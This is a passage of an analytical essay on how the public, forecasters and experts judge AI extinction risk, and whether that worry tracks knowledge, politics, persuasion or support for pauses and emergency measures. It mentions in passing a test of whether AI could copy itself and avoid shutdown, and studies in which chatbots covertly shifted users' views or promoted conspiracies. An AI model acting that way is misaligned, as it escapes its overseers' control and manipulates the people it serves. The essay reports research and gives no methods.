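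On extinction, however, liberals have become clearly more concerned than conservatives. YouGov found that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. In the same month, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans said the risks of AI were very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

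The size of the divide between Democrats and Republicans depends a lot on the question. When YouGov asked in February and March 2026 whether "a technology" would end the human race, without mentioning AI, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned. In the summer survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, Democrats and Republicans differed by five points on whether AI's impact on the country would be negative, but by 22 points on whether the government had done too little to regulate it.

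### Why did only liberals become more worried?

Learning alone poorly explains the 19-point rise in concern among liberals. Even if learning the arguments made a person 40 percentage points more likely to be concerned, which would be a huge effect, about half of all liberals and almost no conservatives would have had to learn them since 2023. Liberals and conservatives follow different news outlets, but warnings from AI companies' own staff have been hard to miss in any of them.

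Differences in AI use don't explain much either. YouGov (2026) found in March that 18% of very liberal Americans used AI regularly, compared with 28% of very conservative ones. In the Annenberg survey, the gap in worry between heavy users and non-users was 25 points. Even if regular use reduced worry by that much, a ten-point difference in use would account for only 2.5 of the 17 points.

That leaves explanations to do with group identity, which fit the trend better. Kahan's is one of them, but the trend doesn't confirm it, because YouGov didn't break its figures down by knowledge, and the divide could be just as wide among people who know nothing about AI. A simpler possibility is that people worry less about a danger when they trust the government to handle it. The president was a Democrat in 2023 and a Republican in 2026, which could have made liberals more worried and conservatives less.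 Some of the change may also have happened without anyone changing their mind, because the people who called themselves liberal in 2026 weren't exactly the same people as in 2023.

The British result is a reason not to treat fear of AI as naturally left-wing. If Reform voters were the most worried about AI in 2024, their worry didn't come from their party's manifesto, which Rethink Priorities says didn't raise the subject.

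A survey could separate these explanations fairly cheaply. It would need a proper test of the risk arguments and the objections to them, a question about political views, and a question about extinction. Researchers could then fit the equation

worry = a + bK + cL + dKL

where *K* is a person's test score and *L* is 1 for liberals and 0 for conservatives. Among people with the same score, liberals are then more worried than conservatives by *c* + *dK*. If learning explains the divide, *b* will be positive and both *c* and *d* will be close to zero, because liberals will be more worried only to the extent that they know more. If Kahan is right, *d* will be positive, and the divide will be widest among the best informed. If *c* is positive and *d* is close to zero, people are following their group regardless of what they know.

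Even then, worried people might have studied the arguments because they were worried. Testing the same people again a year later would show whether the worry or the studying usually comes first. An experiment could also test the influence of politics. Everyone would read the same warning about AI, but a random half would be told it came from a Democratic senator and the rest that it came from a Republican. If liberals and conservatives each found the warning more alarming when told it came from their own side, they would be responding to the messenger as well as to the argument.

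## Does hearing the arguments change people's estimates?

Hearing the arguments usually raises people's estimates a little, mostly among those who are new to the subject. At a Harvard book talk in March 2026, attendees who had heard only a little about AI risk raised their estimates by an average of 12 percentage points in about an hour. None of the self-described experts raised theirs. Headlines and written arguments have had smaller effects. When skeptics and worried experts argued with each other for two months, their estimates were almost 20 points apart at the end.

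### One evening at Harvard

Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spent about 13 minutes summarizing the case that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections he had collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. One objection was that language models may be easier to align than older kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

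About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered the same anonymous survey before and after. Kestin and Soares found that the mean estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but the mean is the better guide here because people chose among seven ranges, so the median could only change by a whole range. Most people, 54 of the 89, chose the same range both times, while 29 chose a higher one and six chose a lower one.

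| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing before, whose estimate also went up. Nine of the 15 people who had heard a little raised their estimates, typically by one range. The experts' −4 comes from just two people, who each probably ticked the next range down. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to engage with the objections Kestin raised, but they concede that two people are weak evidence of a trend.

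Before the talk, people who knew the arguments well gave about the same estimates as people who hardly knew them. This is weak evidence against the idea that knowing the arguments makes people worried. A sample of 89 would usually be enough to detect a correlation of 0.3 but would miss one of 0.2 about half the time, and Field found a correlation of only 0.23 among AI experts.

After the talk, familiarity with the arguments did predict people's estimates, with a correlation of −0.25. Those who had known less beforehand were now more worried than those who had known more. A researcher who polled the audience only after the talk might have concluded that learning about AI risk is reassuring, when in fact the talk had just alarmed the least informed people.

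### What the audience can hide

Who chooses to attend a talk could also hide a real link between knowledge and worry, because some people come because they know the subject and others because it frightens them. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, 200 know the arguments about AI risk and 800 don't. Half of the informed people are worried, compared with a quarter of the rest, so knowledge and worry are linked in the town as a whole. One in ten of the people who are informed, worried or both comes to the talk, but only one in thirty of those who are neither. The audience then has 20 informed people and 40 uninformed people, and half of each group is worried, so the link doesn't appear among those who attend.

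| | Worried, in the town | Calm, in the town | Worried, at the talk | Calm, at the talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know the arguments | 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Don't know them | 200 | 600 | 20 | 20 |

Half of each group at the talk is worried, so the link doesn't appear among attendees. This happens because people who don't know the subject need some other reason to attend, and fear is a common one.

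Selection could also have worked in the opposite direction. Fans of Soares's book know the arguments and tend to believe them, so if many came, the link would be stronger in the audience than in the general population. Nobody knows which kind of attendee was more common, so the lack of a link at Harvard is poor evidence about the public.

The rise in estimates is easier to believe, but without a control group it's hard to know how much of it the arguments caused. Some people change their answers when asked the same question twice, and others may have wanted to please the speaker, even in an anonymous poll. Soares wrote the book, gave the talk and co-wrote the paper, so he had an interest in finding a large effect. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If they left early because they were unconvinced, the paper overstates the effect. Assuming none of them changed their minds, the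 average rise among everyone who took the first survey would be about 4.4 points.

The breakdown by familiarity has its own weakness because Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event. People who were shaken by the talk might have decided that they had known very little beforehand, while people who were unmoved might have decided that they had already known the arguments. That would produce the same pattern even if prior knowledge made no difference.

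The question was conditional on AI companies proceeding largely unimpeded. An attendee who left more afraid of AI but more hopeful that governments would step in could therefore have given a higher answer even if their overall p(doom) had fallen.

Attendees also became more confident in their estimates, by an average of 0.3 points on a five-point scale and by 0.8 points among those who had known only a little. People whose estimates rose tended to gain confidence too, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that these people had really updated their beliefs. That may be right, but a fluent speaker can make people more confident whether or not he is correct, and it's a little worrying that the biggest gain was among people who had spent about an hour on the subject.

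### Headlines and written arguments

Randomized experiments, which have control groups, have found smaller effects. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three, run online in 2024 with 10,800 American and British participants in total. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and the control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ.

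The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. These increases are 6–7% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale, also in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

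These ratings differ from a p(doom) because the question asked how likely it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" each outcome. A person can believe that AI is capable of destroying humanity but almost certainly won't. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the problem and separately asked how likely each outcome was within ten years, but for that question their article reports the effect of the existential headlines only on answers about present harms.

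They mainly wanted to test the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from harms such as bias and misinformation, and they found no consistent sign of this. In the first experiment, the existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points out of five. In the second, people rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result was of borderline significance after correction, and it didn't reappear in the larger third experiment. Present harms also remained the bigger worry in every group. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that such results leave open what happens to funding and to regulators' attention. This is a fair point, because regulators have limited budgets even if people can worry about both kinds of harm at once.

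AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* tests changes in p(doom) more directly, using an informal poll of about 570 Americans in four rounds. Each person estimated the probability that very advanced AI would lead to extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, and estimated it again. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. Estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%.

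Even that small rise may not be due to the arguments. AI Impacts included a dummy argument, which was presented as a case that AI might threaten humanity but said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It did more to raise estimates than two of the ten real arguments, and people rated it the third most compelling. People who answered with a slider also changed their answers much more often than those who typed a number, probably because it's hard to set a slider to the same spot twice.

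The worst-performing real argument was that experts give extinction a substantial probability, such as 5%. A reader of the post suggested that people who started with higher estimates lowered them toward the experts' figure. If so, campaigners who quote the 5% to alarm the public may be reassuring many people instead.

Counterarguments had the largest effect in the AI Impacts poll. An early version printed objections under each argument, and of the 40 people who read one, 21 lowered their estimates and seven raised them. Some of those who lowered their estimates still called the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts describes the poll as "small and scrappy" and didn't check the analysis carefully, but estimates tended to rise instead when it removed the objections. The Harvard audience also heard objections and still raised its estimates, though Soares was there to answer them.

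Other short texts have had little effect. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), a prompt about AI's long-term effects did not significantly change whether officials expected AI to be good or bad for the country up to 2100. Field likewise found no clear effect of brief readings on AI experts. A text that changes people's estimates may still not move them to act. Existential risk was the weakest theme among the messages tested on 1,063 people in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025).

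### Persuasion by chatbot

Conversation might work better than reading, since a chatbot can answer a person's particular objections. The closest good evidence is about universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people who used a specially built chatbot. One openly persuasive conversation shifted opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 64th. Other people spent eight weeks with a chatbot that argued against their view whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. Their opinions shifted by only 0.034 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to just past the 51st, largely because the subject rarely came up.

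If people respond to arguments about extinction risk as they do to arguments about basic income, a chatbot could change a willing listener's views quite a lot, but few people would have the conversation unless someone arranged it. The comparison is loose. Many people have never thought about AI extinction, which could make their opinions easier to change, but it is also a much stranger idea than a monthly payment, which could make them harder to persuade.

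*We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a chatbot built to persuade people about AI risk. The evidence that it works is users' own ratings of how far it changed their minds. Its maker worries that the users who leave a rating may not be typical. Some users gave it zero because they were already convinced, while a few AI safety researchers rated it highly, though they presumably needed little convincing. The ratings therefore seem to reflect approval of the chatbot as much as changes in users' views.

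Even if a proper trial showed that such a chatbot raised people's estimates, it wouldn't show that the new estimates were better. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that a chatbot arguing for conspiracy theories increased belief in them, and that people rated it more highly than one that argued against them. A corrective conversation then reversed the effect. The chatbot became much worse at promoting conspiracies when the researchers told it to use only accurate information. A study of AI risk would be more informative if it limited two chatbots to accurate statements, one arguing that AI is dangerous and the other that it isn't, and compared how far each moved people.

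No one knows how long any of these effects last. Kestin and Soares surveyed people on the same evening, AI Impacts repeated its question within the same poll, and Hoes and Gilardi report no later follow-up. The 12-point rise in worry among newcomers at Harvard could have disappeared within a week.

### Two months of argument

An hour or a paragraph may be too little exposure to the arguments to change people's estimates. After superforecasters and AI experts failed to agree in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly absorbed the case for AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the institute tested that suspicion in April and May 2023.

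The project recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had all put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1%. The other 11 participants were worried experts, most of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, or by others in the effective altruism community. The skeptics first read essays making the case for concern. The two sides then debated on a forum for eight weeks, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with an opponent in which they had to summarize each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert spent 31.

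| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Worried experts | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The worried group started at 25%, the figure Ezra Karger gave in his 2024 interview, and ended at 20%. The skeptics didn't move in any clear direction. Their median rose slightly while their mean fell. Five raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who was correcting a typo.

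Six of the worried experts lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but the skeptics' arguments explain little of the change. Three of the six said that, after the release of GPT-4, governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than they had expected. Another now expected more scenarios in which AI takes over without causing a catastrophe as the project defined it (extinction or a near-total collapse lasting a million years). Only one cited something like an argument, about how often other species had died out after humans appeared, and the last gave no reason.

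Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding was the main problem. In a final survey, each side could list the other's best arguments much as that side did. Skeptics correctly named instrumental convergence and the difficulty of alignment, and worried experts named the difficulty of killing everyone. Some participants still felt that the other group misunderstood them, and people can summarize an argument without understanding why others find it convincing. But these skeptics knew the case for AI risk far better than most people do, and their median forecast was about one in 800.

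But the institute had picked the skeptics because they were skeptical and had given good reasons for their skepticism. This probably excluded people whom the arguments could easily persuade, so the project can't show how an average superforecaster would respond to 80 hours of reading and debate.

### Which disagreements kept them apart?

Different expectations about the next few years explained little of the disagreement. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for events that might settle the dispute by 2030, and turned the best 33 into forecasting questions. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical skeptic and worried expert who started 22.7 points apart, learning the answer would be expected to narrow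 the gap to 21.5 points.

Part of the reason is arithmetic. A consistent forecaster's current probability has to equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. If *q* is the chance that a skeptic now at 0.1% will one day be at 1% or more, then

0.1% ≥ *q* × 1%

so *q* can be at most 10%. A skeptic who expected to be won over would have to be more worried already.

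The two groups also agreed that AI has about a 90% chance of outperforming humans in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100. But they disagreed about when AI will displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median worried expert said 2045, and the median skeptic said 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems will develop deadly goals and how well society will respond.

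The difficulty of killing everyone explains some of the gap, but not most of it. When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the skeptics' median estimate rose to 1%, and the worried experts' was 32%.

These forecasts came from different starting points. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried experts started from the fact that the arrival of humans was very bad for many less intelligent animals. Both starting points are defensible, and another hour of debate is unlikely to change either.

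Evidence might change people's estimates more than debate does. The skeptics said they would update on real demonstrations of AI seeking power, though ordinary progress mattered much less to them. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025. A skeptic could be surprised by this progress and still see no reason to expect extinction.

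Scientists who collaborate with their opponents don't often change each other's minds either, so the forecasters' lack of movement is unremarkable by comparison. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of such scholars in which about 34% said their beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and around 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as "complicated".

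### Why newcomers move more

People who already know the arguments have good reason to change their estimates less than newcomers do. Someone who learned about instrumental convergence ten years ago has already taken it into account, so hearing about it again from Soares gives them no new reason to change their estimate. Also, people who can be persuaded by the arguments have often been persuaded by the second or third hearing, so the well-informed people who remain calm are mostly those who have already found the arguments unconvincing.

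Newcomers' estimates are probably easier to move in either direction, as AI Impacts' experience with counterarguments suggests. They may depend a good deal on whether newcomers first hear from Soares or from, say, Narayanan and Kapoor. Nobody seems to have tested this by randomly assigning newcomers to one or the other and asking for their estimates again six months later.

If the arguments change people's estimates mostly in the first few encounters, the link between knowledge and worry should be clearest when comparing people who have heard nothing with people who have heard something. The link should be weak among AI researchers, many of whom have at least come across the idea. A survey could therefore find only a small correlation among experts even if the arguments changed many of their estimates years earlier.

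## Do people who expect a catastrophe support stronger measures?

They do to some extent. Americans who think AI could cause human extinction are more likely than others to support pausing its development, and people who expect the world to end soon, from whatever cause, are more willing to support measures as drastic as martial law. But AI safety rules are also popular with people who aren't worried about extinction, and most people who are worried don't want AI development to stop.

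### Slowing down is more popular than stopping

In September 2026, Quinnipiac University asked Americans to choose among four options for what US AI companies should do. Slowing down was the most popular, at 47%, while 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated. CBS News also found that Americans would rather slow AI development than stop it. In Public First's poll for Politico, 48% supported a pause and 31% supported continuing.

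The Politico poll shows more support for stopping, probably at least partly because Quinnipiac also offered slowing down, which would attract some people who would choose a pause if the only alternative were to carry on. Quinnipiac's wording also doesn't specify how long companies would have to stop, so people could choose stopping whether they think a safety evaluation takes three months or that nobody will ever know how to do one.

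Answers about speed are even harder to translate into support for a policy, because a person can think AI is moving too fast and still not trust the government to slow it down. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported a September poll in which half of voters said AI was moving too fast. In the AP-NORC poll in October, 64% of adults said the same.

More people support rules for AI than support any change in its pace. In the Quinnipiac poll, 91% thought it was important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% opposed this. According to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, and as many wanted it to prioritize protecting workers. Ortutay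 and Sanders report that about half thought promoting innovation was highly important, and slightly fewer said so about competing with China, which is President Trump's reason for not slowing down. People can call several goals important without choosing between them, so Quinnipiac's question about safety standards, which mentions a downside, is better evidence of what they would accept.

These totals limit how much overlap there can be between people who fear extinction and people who want AI slowed or stopped, but they don't show the actual overlap. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival and 30% wanted to stop AI. Even if everyone who wanted to stop it was concerned, at least 43% of Americans, or nearly six in ten of those concerned, didn't choose to stop it.

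The same arithmetic shows that many people want rules without fearing extinction. While 25% of Americans weren't concerned about human survival, 86% supported independent standards, so at least 11% supported the standards without being concerned, which is at least 44% of the unconcerned. They may distrust the industry, since 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

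### Who supports a pause?

Rethink Priorities compared fear and policy preferences in the same people in April 2023, soon after an open letter called for a pause on some kinds of AI research. It surveyed 2,444 US adults online and adjusted the results to represent the population. In the question, it told respondents that some technology leaders had signed the letter and others disagreed with it. An estimated 51% supported a pause, 25% opposed it and 20% were neutral.

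People were more likely to support the pause if they thought AI was more likely to cause extinction within 50 years, worried more about AI in their daily lives, or expected it to do more harm than good. Those who clearly expected more good than harm were especially likely to oppose the pause.

The evidence is weaker for regulation. An estimated 70% of adults thought a federal agency should regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. People who were worried or expected extinction tended to be more in favor, but neither link was robust. A sample of 2,444 is large enough to detect a strong link, so any link is probably weak. Support for regulation may already have been so widespread that fear could increase it only slightly. About 28% of adults worried a fair amount or more about AI, so at least 42% wanted regulation while worrying little or not at all.

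Most supporters of the pause weren't expecting extinction either. The pause had the support of 51% of adults, but only 22% thought AI was even moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years. So at least 29% of adults, more than half of the pause's supporters, backed it without thinking extinction was that likely.

Comparing age groups would have given a misleading answer, because the oldest respondents were the most supportive of a pause, yet older people were less likely to think AI would cause extinction. Women were also more supportive of a pause than men, although they were more skeptical that AI would ever become more intelligent than people.

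Suppose, for example, that 40 out of 100 young people expect extinction, but only 10 out of 100 old people do. Among the young, 60% of those who expect it support a pause, compared with 40% of the rest. Among the old, the figures are 80% and 60%. Then 48 of the young people and 62 of the old people support a pause. In both age groups, people who expect extinction are 20 points more likely to support a pause, but the old group still has more supporters, even though fewer of its members expect extinction.

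Comparisons between political groups can mislead in the same way, because a person's opinion of government can affect their answers about policy, whatever they think of AI. Rethink Priorities found that Democrats favored federal regulation more than other people did, but found no such difference on the pause, possibly because people imagined researchers pausing voluntarily, without government involvement. The 2026 Annenberg survey also found that the parties differed far more on regulation than on whether AI would harm the country.

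Even among individuals, the link between expecting extinction and supporting a pause may come from a general dislike of AI. Someone who finds AI creepy might say that extinction is likely and that they support a pause, without basing either answer on the other. Someone who already wants a pause might exaggerate the danger to justify it. Rethink Priorities found that daily worry was more strongly associated with expecting net harm from AI than with expecting extinction, perhaps because losing a job is easier to imagine.

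Concern about AI ending humanity has grown since 2023 in YouGov's polls, at least among liberals, but support for a pause doesn't appear to have grown with it. Support was 51% in Rethink Priorities' survey and 48% in Politico's poll three years later. If fear of extinction were the main reason people want a pause, support should have risen. The comparison is weak evidence, because the two pollsters worded their questions differently and used different kinds of samples.

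### What do experts want?

AI researchers seem less willing than the public to rule out a technology. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, they were less than half as likely as the public to agree that developers should never build AI with subjective experience. But that question covers only one unusual kind of AI, so it is weak evidence of how researchers would vote on a ban on superintelligent systems.

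Many researchers who take the risk seriously haven't wanted to slow AI development. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 58% gave an extremely bad long-run outcome at least a 5% chance, but only about 35% said that slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. So at least roughly 23% of the researchers gave such an outcome a 5% chance or more but didn't choose slower progress. This is more surprising than the public's answers, because the question was explicitly about humanity's future, not about convenience or profits.

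Researchers' opinions may have changed since then. A newer survey that Sandle reported in 2026 found that more than half of the researchers surveyed favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. But without the same researchers' estimates of the risk, we can't tell whether the most alarmed were also the most likely to support this.

In Field's small survey of experts, those who wanted AGI never to be built were much more doubtful that we can always turn AIs off than those who wanted it soon. The handful of safety researchers in the sample may account for part of this difference. The question was also about control, so the answers don't show how likely these experts thought a catastrophe was.

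One way to see why equally alarmed people can want different things is to write down when a measure would seem worthwhile to someone:

p × e × L > C

Here *p* is the probability of a catastrophe, *e* is the share of that risk the measure would remove, *L* is how bad the catastrophe would be, and *C* is the cost of the measure, including any benefits of AI that it would delay. Suppose someone thinks the risk is 20%, but expects an American pause to remove only a hundredth of it because companies elsewhere would keep developing AI. That person expects the pause to reduce the risk by 0.2 percentage points. Someone who thinks the risk is only 0.2%, but expects a pause to remove all of it, expects the same reduction.

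Few people do this calculation before answering a pollster, but it helps explain the results so far. Independent safety standards burden most people very little, so even a person with a low *p* can support them. A pause is a greater burden, so alarm should have more effect on whether people support it. Martial law would be a heavy burden on almost everybody, so probably only very alarmed people would support it, and only if they thought it would work.

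### Support for martial law and revolution

The most direct evidence on such measures comes from research on belief in the apocalypse. Billet, White and colleagues (2026) studied how people who think the world will end respond to global risks, in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*. They developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people in total, published their hypotheses and analysis plan, and then surveyed 1,409 Americans.

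In *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End*, Felton (2026) reports on a sample of Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people. About 29% of them agreed that the world would end in their lifetime.

The questionnaire has 25 items, which measure five beliefs:

- closeness, or how soon the end will come
- human cause, or whether people's actions will bring it about
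- divine cause, or whether God or another supernatural force will
- personal control, or how much influence a person feels they have over it
- whether the end will ultimately be good or bad

Billet and colleagues then randomly assigned each participant to read about one of five categories of risk. DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) gives examples of each: debt crises for economic risk, natural disasters for environmental risk, nuclear war for geopolitical risk, a pandemic for societal risk, and AI and disinformation for technological risk. Participants rated how severe the risk was and how far they could tolerate its effects.

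Respondents also rated their support for three extreme actions to address the risk: spending 10% of US GDP on it, imposing martial law, and, in the paper's words, "completely overthrowing the current government and social order". The first would cost roughly $3 trillion a year, about three times what the country spends on defense, but Congress could lawfully vote for it. Martial law would give the state far more power, while a revolution would destroy the existing state, so someone who wants soldiers to shut down the AI companies has little in common with someone who wants to overthrow the government.

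The main results, as Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, and StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) describe them, were:

| Belief | What people who held it more strongly tended to do |
|---|---|
| The end is close | See the risk as more severe and support extreme action more |
| Humans will cause it | See the risk as more severe; accounts conflict on extreme action |
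| God or another supernatural force will cause it | Support extreme action less |
| I have some control over it | Tolerate the risk more and support extreme action more |
| It will ultimately be good | Tolerate the risk more and support extreme action more |

Billet and colleagues found that people who thought the end was near were more willing to support drastic steps against present threats. According to UCI School of Social Ecology's *Apocalypse now?*, earlier research had instead suggested that people who expect the apocalypse have short time horizons and care less about the future.

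In the same release, Billet says that dread of a climate apocalypse undermines young people's motivation to tackle climate change. This and the survey finding could both be true, though they seem opposed, because saying in a survey that you support martial law takes no effort, unlike tackling climate change.

The results for divine cause and personal control fit the formula above. Someone who thinks God has already decided the matter has no reason to expect martial law to change the outcome, so *e* is close to zero however near the end seems. Someone who feels able to influence the outcome has a higher *e*. If the same is true of AI, two people equally sure of a catastrophe could disagree completely about emergency measures because one of them thinks it's already too late to prevent it.

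### Does blaming humans predict extreme action?

The belief that humans will cause the end of the world is especially relevant to AI, because people who fear extinction from AI expect a human invention to cause it. Accounts of the study differ on whether people with this belief are more supportive of extreme action or only see risks as more severe.

Press releases from the UCI School of Social Ecology and UBC Psychology (*Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*) report that people who expected the world to end soon and blamed humans for it saw global risks as greater and were more willing to support extreme action. The two releases are worded almost identically, so they count as one source. Felton also reports that people who blamed humans were more likely to support extreme action. Petrova and StudyFinds link the belief only to perceived risk.

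The press releases use one sentence to link two beliefs, closeness and human cause, to two outcomes, perceived risk and support for extreme action. That sentence would be loosely true even if closeness predicted both outcomes and human cause predicted only perceived risk. Petrova reports the results one belief at a time, which makes a mix-up less likely, and doesn't list human cause among the beliefs that predict support for extreme action. StudyFinds doesn't list it either, but that isn't conclusive because it also leaves out the link between closeness and support for extreme action. It seems safest to treat the link between human cause and perceived risk as established, and the link between human cause and support for extreme action as unconfirmed.

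### An unexplained result

People who thought the end of the world would be a good thing were more supportive of extreme action to address global threats. In the formula, *L* is negative for these people, so they shouldn't support any action to prevent a catastrophe. Billet and colleagues also found this puzzling. They checked whether religious fundamentalism or conspiratorial thinking could explain the result, but it remained.

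The choice of extreme actions may partly explain this. Someone who expects a better world to follow the end of this one might like the idea of overthrowing the social order even if it wouldn't stop a pandemic or a debt crisis. Looking at the three actions separately would test this. If people with a positive view of the apocalypse support revolution but not spending 10% of GDP, they probably aren't trying to prevent a catastrophe.

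The same problem could affect the result for closeness. People who have given up on the current system might agree both that the world will end soon and that someone should overthrow the government. The team controlled for neuroticism and political conservatism, among other things, but neither is a good measure of hostility to the system, and that hostility exists on both the left and the right.

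Age is another possible factor. StudyFinds reports that younger participants held stronger apocalyptic beliefs than older ones in most of the religious groups. Part of that difference probably arises because a 25-year-old and an 80-year-old who both expect the world to end in 2070 will give different answers about whether it will happen in their lifetime. If young people also favor drastic change for other reasons, believing the end is near would correlate with supporting extreme action unless the statistical controls removed the effect of age.

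### How strong are the links?

According to StudyFinds, end-of-world beliefs accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were and about 16% of the variation in how much risk they would tolerate. If those figures are for all five beliefs together, they correspond to correlations of about 0.39 and 0.40, which are fairly strong for a survey of attitudes. Field found a considerably weaker correlation, −0.23, between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated.

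StudyFinds contrasts the 15% with a figure of less than 6% for political conservatism, but the second figure is how much of the variation in end-of-world beliefs conservatism explains. It doesn't measure how well conservatism predicts people's response to risk, so the comparison can't show that apocalyptic belief matters more than politics.

StudyFinds gives no comparable figure for support for extreme action, the response that matters most here, or for any of the five beliefs separately. The direction of the results is therefore much clearer than their size. Billet and colleagues call end-of-world beliefs "uniquely predictive" of all three responses, which means that the beliefs improve a prediction based on the other factors, but the improvement could be small.

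Even a strong link between expecting a catastrophe and supporting martial law wouldn't mean that many people support it. Suppose 2% of people who think the end is far away support martial law, and 8% of those who think it is near. The second group would be four times as likely to support it, but 92% of them still wouldn't. A milder measure, such as a large increase in spending, could have a weaker link but much wider support, with half of the first group and two-thirds of the second in favor.

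### Do the results apply to AI?

The 1,409 participants were split across five categories, so only about 280 answered about technological risk. In a group of that size, a true correlation of 0.2 could easily be measured as anything from about 0.09 to 0.31. The main results combine all five categories, so a link that is strong for nuclear war and absent for technology could look moderate overall.

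AI was also only part of the technological category. Some of the 280 may have been thinking mainly about disinformation, and people who would accept martial law to prevent extinction might well refuse it to stop disinformation. Others may have been thinking about AI taking jobs.

The questions about the end of the world weren't about AI either. DW quotes Billet as saying that some people mean human extinction, others the collapse or transformation of civilization, and others the destruction of the Earth by a comet or solar flare. A person who expects Christ to return in ten years and one who expects a misaligned AI in ten years could get the same score for how close they think the end is, though only the second has a p(doom) in the usual sense.

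Someone convinced by the argument for AI extinction risk probably thinks that the end could be near, that humans rather than God would cause it, and that it would be terrible. In Billet and colleagues' results, people who think the end is near tend to support extreme action more, as do people who don't believe in a divine cause. But people who think the end will be terrible tend to support it less than people who think it will be good, and many people who fear AI must feel that they have no control over it. Without knowing the size of each effect, we can't predict from the study whether such a person would support extreme action more than average, although their belief that the end could be near gives some reason to expect it.

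Billet and colleagues also didn't measure what people knew about the arguments for AI risk. Either the philosophical literature or a disaster film could have convinced a participant that humans will destroy the world. The study therefore can't show whether better-informed people are more or less willing to support emergency powers than equally worried people who know less.

The team randomly assigned people to read about technology or pandemics, which makes the two groups similar and allows a fair comparison of responses to the two risks. But the team couldn't randomly assign the belief that the world is ending, so these problems remain, and the link between that belief and support for extreme action is still a correlation.

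A closer test for AI would check whether people in the technology group who thought the risk was more severe also gave more support to each of the three actions. That would measure alarm about a particular threat rather than about the end of the world in general. The survey asked both questions, and the team has posted supplementary data online, so this may not require a new study. A new study would still be better if it asked about extinction from AI alone and replaced revolution with something that people worried about AI have proposed, such as an international ban.

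## Why do most people who believe in the risk do little about it?

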